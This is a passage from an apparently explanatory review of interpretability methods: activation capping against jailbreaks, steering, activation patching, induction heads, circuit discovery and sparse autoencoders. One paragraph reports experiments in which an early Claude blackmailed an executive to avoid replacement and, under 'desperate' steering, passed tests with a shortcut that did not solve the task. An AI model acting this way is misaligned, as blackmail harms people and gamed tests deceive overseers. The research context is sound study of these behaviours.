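$$h' = h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0).$$

In the example with $h = (2, 1)$, a minimum of 3 moves the activation to (2.6, 1.8), while a minimum of 1 leaves it unchanged. The researchers set the minimum $\tau$ to roughly the default assistant's average and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% in relative terms, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks worked before, 26% to 35% would still work. The researchers chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the result would probably be somewhat worse on new ones.

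Models also move along the axis without intervention. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. They drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them on the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted a model's position well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but not how far it had moved since its last reply (0.10). Distance from the assistant was moderately correlated with harmful answers to a later question (0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone can't explain the harmful answers, because "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more of them.

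Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues added it to base models, which have learned only to continue text, and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The models then described more supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings.

In 2026, Anthropic reported similar experiments with emotion concepts in Claude. In one test, the model learns from emails that it is about to be replaced and that an executive involved in the decision is having an affair. According to IT Brief Australia, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding a "calm" vector lowered it. In another test, Claude was given programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The Decoder describes a case where activations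 along the "desperate" direction rose with each failed attempt, until Claude found a shortcut that passed the tests without solving the general problem. Steering towards "desperate" made such cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. Since the two vectors had opposite effects, there is some evidence that the changes in behaviour were not caused by a general disruption of the model. The results show that these directions influence behaviour, but they do not establish that the model feels anything.

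The refusal direction mentioned earlier is another example of this kind.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

An average effect can hide many failures. Braun measured them in the study of 36 behaviours mentioned earlier, using questions with two possible answers. For example, one question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the target behaviour is preferring the immediate reward. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference of means from 250 pairs of answers, added it at layer 13 of 32, and tested it on 500 other questions. Braun then measured how much this changed the logit difference, which is the target answer's logit minus the other answer's logit.

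Steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average shift was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits, depending on how Braun had written the training prompts. Shifts of this size multiply the odds of the target answer by about 8 to 23. For the six least steerable behaviours, some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on average.

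Two geometric measures of the training data predicted these differences. One is how closely the activation difference for each pair of answers aligns with the average difference. Suppose one behaviour has the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (1, 3) and (1, −3). Averaging gives both behaviours the same steering vector, (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the individual differences is 1 for the first behaviour but 0.32 for the second, where it fits neither pair well.

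The other measure makes the separation mentioned earlier precise, by dividing the distance between positive and negative examples by their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Here $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two groups' extents along the direction. Higher separability went with larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship across several model families, after controlling for the main confounders.

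Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. The experiments with different training prompts only partly fit this explanation. Braun wrote seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. For the same behaviour, the different kinds produced vectors with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but none steered clearly better than the others. Adding instructions or examples made the individual differences agree more closely, which should have improved steering if agreement caused success. The measures therefore help predict which behaviours will be hard to steer, but raising agreement by changing the prompts doesn't make those behaviours easier to steer.

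Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A vector that works in tests on single questions may therefore fail later in a long exchange.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting, where a user simply asks the model to mention a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights or adds trained parts. It tests two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of sparse autoencoders. Most methods learned from 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

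To evaluate steering, Wu and colleagues had another language model give each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so any zero rating makes it zero, even if the response mentions the concept in every sentence. They chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

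| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | – | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting had the highest average score. On the smaller model, it tied with the best fine-tuning method at about 0.7. On the larger model, it scored 1.07, compared with about 0.77 for that method. With every steering method, the models followed instructions less well as steering strength increased.

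The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. This agrees with the results of Marks and Tegmark on truth. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, trains a direction both to detect a concept and to make responses containing it more likely. Like the difference of means, it steers by adding a multiple of one vector, but it scores more than twice as high. A single direction can therefore steer much better than the difference of means suggests.

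Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that sparse autoencoders scored too low on the benchmark because their automatic labels were often poor. They relabelled dictionary entries by matching them with tags users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". For several forums, the selected entries steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as the fine-tuning method LoRA, although prompting still did better. However, they kept only the best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each entry. Prompting also scored higher with their labels than with the old ones, perhaps because the concepts were simpler. Their result shows that dictionaries contain some entries that steer well, but not that they contain one for every concept a user might choose.

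Performing worse than a prompt is a serious drawback for a control method but a smaller one for a research tool, because a prompt can change a model's behaviour without revealing anything about the activations responsible.

### When the output changes for the wrong reason

If moving activations along a direction changes the model's behaviour, later layers must respond to that direction, which a successful probe can't show. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how a direction can pass both tests without being the one the model normally uses.

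Suppose a layer has three dimensions, and a feature is either +1 or −1. The first coordinate records the feature, but later layers ignore it. The second also records it, and later layers use it. The third is always 0 on real inputs, although later layers would react if it changed. The activation is then (1, 1, 0) or (−1, −1, 0), and the output is

$$y = x_2 + 2x_3,$$

which equals the feature.

A probe along the direction $v = (1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ works perfectly, because the extent is 0.71 when the feature is +1 and −0.71 when it is −1. Makelov and colleagues studied subspace patching, an intervention that replaces the extent along a direction with its value from a run on another input. Patching a run with the feature at −1 from a run with +1 adds (1, 0, 1) and produces (0, −1, 1). The output changes from −1 to 1, as it would if the feature had changed, but the second coordinate, which the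 model normally uses, is still −1. The patch took the feature's value from the first coordinate and changed the output through the third, along a pathway that is normally dormant.

Ablation doesn't expose the mistake. Projecting $v$ out of (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the output drops from 1 to 0, as though the model had lost the feature. A better test is to split $v$ into the part that later layers ignore and the part they read, and to patch only the part they read. In this example, that part is the third coordinate, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it doesn't change the output and the illusion disappears.

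MLP blocks create many opportunities for such accidents. If a block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, its output matrix maps at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neurons' activations to zero. Makelov and colleagues reported real cases in two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and recalling facts. They didn't reject patching altogether, and also presented a case where it found a direction that fitted an earlier analysis of the model's circuit.

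Wu, Geiger and others replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. They showed that it can also cover explanations most researchers would accept as correct, and argued that the reported cases came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The illusion in the example is still logically possible, but the reply means that finding an ignored component in a direction isn't enough to dismiss that direction.

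The risk depends on how researchers find the direction. In the example, the difference of means is (2, 2, 0), which leaves out the dormant coordinate because that coordinate never varies. A direction trained for its effect on the output can use any pathway that works, including a dormant one. ReFT-r1's higher steering score is therefore not evidence that its directions are closer to the ones the model uses.

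## Finding circuits by swapping activations between prompts

Moving activations along a direction can show that later layers respond to it, but not which components write or read it. To find those components, researchers run a model on two similar prompts and copy the output of one component at a time from one run into the other. This method, activation patching, is the standard way to look for circuits.

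### One patched run, step by step

A good model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer to "John" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. The logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", measures how strongly the model prefers one answer. With invented numbers, the test goes as follows:

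1. **Clean run.** The model processes the first prompt, and the researchers store the output of every component. The logit difference is 3.0, so "Mary" is about 20 times as likely as "John".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes the second prompt. The logit difference is −1.0.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the second prompt again, but the researchers overwrite the output of one attention head with its stored output from the clean run. All later components compute their outputs as usual from this changed input. The logit difference is now 2.2.

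The patch has restored

$$\frac{2.2-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = \frac{3.2}{4.0} = 80\%$$

of the difference between the two prompts. The percentages for different heads need not add up to 100, because one head may simply pass on what another has written.

Patching can only detect components whose output differs between the two prompts. Both prompts should be followed by a name, so a component that signals "a name comes next" has much the same output in both runs, and patching misses it. The choice of prompts therefore determines which part of the computation the test examines.

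In the example, patching restores the correct answer in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the reverse and damage a clean run by inserting corrupted activations, and the results can differ. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, restoring one fully restores the correct answer, while damaging one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect, while damaging one destroys the answer.

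Researchers also choose between patching nodes and patching edges. Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one later component receives. Researchers can patch a single edge because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so they can swap one term without changing the others. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but about 32,000 edges if a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Nodes can also be smaller units, such as neurons.

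### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers. In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token is "ley". At the first "ley", the earlier head, called the previous-token head, records that the preceding token was "Durs". At the second "Durs", the query of the later head, called an induction head, matches the key that contains this information, so the head attends to the first "ley" and raises the logit for "ley". The induction head works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

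Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head as an attention head that passes two tests on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. They propose that these heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They measure this improvement by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads form in the same period. One-layer models don't show this jump or form induction heads.

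Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. They let each key include part of the key before it,

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $s$ between 0 and 1. A single layer can then match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of it. For their large models, Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations and relied mainly on correlations.

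Later ablations confirm that induction heads contribute to in-context learning but don't establish how much of it they explain. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that removing them hurts performance more when the prompt contains worked examples than when it doesn't. Blocking only their characteristic attention pattern did about as much damage as removing them. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest induction head from small open models had a statistically significant effect on copying in three models and a weak or absent effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did comparable or greater damage (2.16 against 1.41 in Pythia 70M, on the study's scale), so other components are also involved.

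### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes the most-studied circuit in a language model. The paper examined how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names.

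The task can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. To find out whether the model does this, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the one from the head straight to the logits. The corrupted sentences contained three unrelated names, none repeated. The team identified 26 heads in seven groups.

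| Group | Role | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Attend from the end of the prompt to "Mary" and raise its logit | Patching their direct route to the output sharply lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | Attend to the same name but lower its logit | Patching the same route raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject | Patching their route to the name movers' queries moves attention back to the first "John" |
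| Duplicate-token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before | In random sequences, they attend to the earlier copy of the current token |
| Induction heads | Detect the repetition through the token after the first "John" | They pass both induction tests on random tokens |
| Previous-token heads | Mark that token for the induction heads | Patching their route to the induction heads' keys affects the logit difference |
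| Backup name movers | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | They affect the output directly once the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the name movers copy whatever they attend to. They fed these heads various names and looked at which logits their output would raise. The input name was among the top five in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

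Together with the duplicate-token heads, the induction heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself, which is unexpected for induction heads. Patching in their output from sentences with a different position signal produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced under 8%. A head's behaviour on random tokens therefore doesn't fully reveal what it does in a particular circuit.

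If the account is right that the model uses repetition to rule out "John", mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John, the error rate was 0.4%. This successful prediction is modest evidence at level L6, because someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

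The account does not cover the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running normally throughout. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and backup heads

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average on the three-name sentences. The full model $M$ has $F(M) = 3.56$. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap $|F(M)-F(C)|$, which is 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference.

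Later studies often use a normalised version,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the score on the task and $\varnothing$ is the model with every edge corrupted. This is the same calculation as the 80% in the first example. The result exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the full model, and is negative if it does worse than the corrupted one.

A high value shows that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on these prompts, as long as the rest of the model supplies neutral values. This is evidence of functional substitution (L4). It doesn't explain what the components compute, which is why each group in the table above needed a separate test. It also doesn't rule out other ways the model could produce the answer.

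To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all the known ones at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Four had already behaved much like name movers before the removal, while the others had attended to names in different ways. Because of this effect, known as self-repair, removing a component may hardly hurt the model even when that component normally contributes most to the result. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this.

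To catch missing backups, they introduced a second criterion. A circuit is complete if

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of its components, where $\setminus K$ means that those components are knocked out as well. Suppose that two separate groups of heads can each produce a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the first group scores 3, exactly like the full model, and is perfectly faithful. But without the first group, the circuit's score falls to 0 while the model still scores 3.

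Even 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, so researchers can only test a sample. Randomly chosen sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. A search that built up $K$ one component at a time to maximize the gap found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete in ways that nobody has explained. Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, although it was easier to prove incomplete.

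### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part with an algorithm called ACDC. It begins with the complete graph $G$ and works from the output back to the input:

1. At each component, it takes one incoming edge and replaces the activation on it with the one from the corrupted prompt.
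2. It measures how far the output probabilities of the remaining graph $H$ now differ from the full model's, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
3. If the divergence grows by less than a threshold $\tau$, that is, if $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$, it removes the edge for good. It then moves on to the next edge.

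One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. It tended to miss the negative name movers because a circuit scores better on the task without them, and it found them only with very small thresholds, which keep many more edges. Results also depended on the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges.

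The other drawback is cost, since ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ carries $z_u$ in the clean run and $z'_u$ in the corrupted one, the estimated change in the score $m$ is

$$\Delta m \approx (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m,$$

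where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ in the clean run. It treats the model as if it were linear between the two activations.

This approximation can fail badly. Suppose the score is $\min(z, 1)$, with $z=3$ in the clean run and $z=0$ in the corrupted one. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $z=3$ is zero, so the estimated effect is $-3\times 0=0$.

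Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Their method blends the two prompts' input embeddings in several proportions and averages the gradients from each blend. With five steps, and if $z$ changes in proportion to the blend, the method computes gradients in the example at $z=0.6$, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at $z=0.6$ and 0 at the other four points, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is $-3\times 0.2=-0.6$. This still underestimates the size of the effect, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Using five steps takes about five times as many gradient computations.

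Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with real patching of individual edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For subject–verb agreement, plain attribution patching found only completely unfaithful circuits when limited to fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because it underestimated the importance of the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block. EAP-IG avoided this error. But on the indirect-object task, both approximations levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while real patching quickly passed 0.8.

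Researchers can easily miss these failures when they judge a method by how many components its circuits share with a known circuit. This overlap treats all components alike, but a circuit needs to contain the few edges that matter. Hanna and colleagues found circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category, with a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scores 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scores only 0.20 on the category task.

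All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single policy by reinforcement learning to prune circuits for twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small, starting from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. After brief extra training on each of seven new behaviours, the policy found circuits of 290 to 700 edges that scored between 0.89 and 0.995 on a KL-based measure of faithfulness. Searching separately for each behaviour still gave smaller circuits with less computation. The policy automates only the search, so a person still has to work out what the components do.

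### The choice of replacement value

Researchers remove a component by replacing its activation with another value. Zero is the simplest choice but, as with directional ablation, it may be far from the usual value. They can instead use the average activation over a set of prompts or the activation from one corrupted prompt. Both remove what varies between the prompts and keep what they have in common. For example, if the prompts are sentences about people giving things to each other, both replacements preserve the information that a name comes next, which zeros destroy.

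Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such choices affect the 87% figure. Replacing activations with those from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did removing the heads outside the circuit at every token position instead of only at the positions the circuit specifies. Testing edges instead of nodes raised it. The combination that best matches the original hypothesis, edges at specified positions, gave a median score well above 100%. The circuit then gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole model does, so it must lack something that normally reduces that advantage.

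The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, in which large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual prompts varied widely, with outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

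The choice of replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program rather than trained, that calculates the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Swapping in activations from another prompt therefore changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing them with zeros removes the information and the model fails. Three search algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model and another compiled one. All three recovered the correct circuit perfectly when Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of replacement that the algorithms used in their search.

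### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. They drew each pair from four tasks: indirect-object identification, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the prompt lists what is in several boxes and the model must name the contents of one. The table gives the normalised faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the model's edges. Each cell shows the score on the first task, then the second.

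| Model and search method | Tasks | Circuit from first task | Circuit from second task | Circuit from mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG | Addition / entity binding | 0.92 / −0.17 | 0.12 / 0.60 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EAP-IG | Entity binding / sequences | 0.60 / 0.02 | −0.12 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.81 |
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | Indirect object / sequences | 0.63 / 0.24 | −0.47 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.63 |
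| GPT-2 small, real patching | Indirect object / sequences | 0.82 / 0.14 | −0.15 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching | Addition / entity binding | 0.92 / −0.13 | 0.02 / 0.49 | 0.71 / 0.08 |

In the first row, each task's own circuit is nearly useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit works for both because it includes edges from each. Of its edges, 28% also occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search has combined two mechanisms, which the faithfulness scores don't reveal. The last row is an exception because the mixed circuit works for only one of the tasks.

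Circuits this large can more easily contain such mixtures. Llama 3.1 8B has about a million edges in this graph, so 5% is about 50,000, more than enough for two mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges in GPT-2 small.

Prompts for a single task can differ in subtle ways that affect whether a circuit works. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each task, such as sentences with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed only if the drop in score exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 cases, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on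 questions about the eighth.

A transfer that works in only one direction is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence that a model handles variants of the same task using different mechanisms. They occurred only in the indirect-object and entity-binding tasks.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before the search, according to which edges matter on each one. Without task labels, their clustering method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, it largely separated the variants in the seven clearest pairs, but only four of these pairs yielded circuits that clearly covered different variants. For the other 129 pairs, its groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Attribution graphs avoid the grouping problem by tracing one prompt at a time, but they provide less information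 about the task as a whole.

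## Sparse dictionaries learned from activations

A circuit diagram is hard to read if its nodes are polysemantic neurons or whole attention heads. Probes find more readable directions, but only for concepts that someone has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The method draws on decades of research on sparse coding, as Barez and colleagues point out.

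### Encoder, decoder and loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a standard version. For an activation $x$, the encoder computes the strength of each latent (dictionary entry) $i$, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The bias $b_i$ acts as a threshold when it is negative, and $c$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all these values to minimise the average of

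$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, and $\lambda$ scales the amount. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents the network from lowering the penalty just by making strengths tiny and directions very long.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions of length 1: "French" (1, 0), "cooking" (0, 1) and "law" (−0.8, −0.6). The encoder reads along the same directions with a bias of −0.5 each, the offset is zero, and $\lambda = 1$. For the activation (3, 0.4), the encoder computes

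- 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "French",
- 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 for "cooking", which the ReLU turns into 0, and
- −2.64 − 0.5 = −3.14 for "law", which also becomes 0.

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0). It misses the activation by (0.5, 0.4), a squared error of 0.41, and the penalty is 2.5, so the loss is 2.91. Strengths of 3 for "French" and 0.4 for "cooking" would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty would raise the loss to 3.4. The SAE therefore activates only the "French" latent. The missing 0.4 may have been interference or a faint trace of cooking. The SAE also gives "French" a strength of 2.5 instead of 3. Researchers call this error shrinkage, and it arises because the penalty grows with the strength of each latent, not only with the number of active latents.

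### Variants and transcoders

Two popular variants avoid shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest encoder values. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Its training penalises the number of active latents directly. In the example, without the biases, TopK with $k=1$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both give "French" a strength of 3 and the rest 0, which cuts the squared error to 0.16. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary. A third variant, BatchTopK, fixes only the average number over a batch of activations.

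Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead latents, which never activate. Shi and colleagues report that without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's TopK experiments. A better initialization of the encoder and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining error kept the share of dead latents to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training the collection took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

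A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. An SAE receives an activation and returns an approximation of the same activation. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it imitates a step of the computation. This makes connections between layers easier to calculate. If an earlier latent has strength $z_i$ and output direction $d_i$, its direct contribution to a later latent with encoder weights $w_j$ is

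$$z_i\,(d_i\cdot w_j).$$

The second factor is the same for every input. With SAEs, the path through an MLP depends on the input, because the signal passes through the block's nonlinear function. The formula describes the transcoder, though, so it holds for the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP accurately. Published results on that accuracy are mixed. Dunefsky and colleagues found in 2024 that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, while the Gemma Scope paper found them worse than SAEs in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that it compared. Later work on deployed models is based on cross-layer transcoders, which write to several layers at once.

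### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) turned to SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* after failing to train language models with interpretable neurons. They had allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with an example in which four equally common features never occur together and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only the first feature, the model assigns probability 1 to the correct token in a quarter of cases and splits probability evenly among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of $\tfrac34\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for two features, the model always splits probability evenly between two tokens, which lowers the loss to $\ln 2 \approx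 0.69$.

Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and decomposed its activations after training. The model had a single layer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. For latents that seemed to represent recognisable tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, they calculated how much more likely those tokens were when the latent was active.

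*Towards Monosemanticity* deliberately avoids stronger methods such as basis pursuit, which might recover information that the model itself can't use. An SAE's encoder, by contrast, is about as powerful as an MLP layer. The paper acknowledges that it has no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE has worked, and it takes no position on whether a model really consists of features or features are just a convenient description.

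In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones.

To rate interpretability, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, compare a latent's description with about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the text). They tested four latents with simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations fitted the descriptions very well, but weak ones fitted less well, and the bridge latent responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Random latents also scored better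 than random neurons. However, these ratings measure only whether the concept is present when the latent is active. The researchers found it much harder to test whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present.

The best-known result is a steering experiment in which Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers fixed the bridge latent at ten times its highest natural value. A latent for programming errors gives better evidence because they both raised and lowered it. It responded to a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. With the latent set at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. With it set at minus five times the maximum, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

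These values are far outside the normal range, whereas ablation (removing a latent) shows what the latent contributes at its natural strength. In one example, the model has to complete the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" with either "sad" or "happy". The two latents whose removal most affected this choice represented wanting to be alone and sadness.

Templeton and colleagues also showed that the dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how often it occurred in the training data. If the trend continues, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. A dictionary can still capture a concept that has no latent of its own, since latents for "large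 non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco. A dictionary with 4 million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven, each for something more specific. This pattern, called splitting, could mean that larger dictionaries reveal finer concepts in the model, but the training loss can also cause it.

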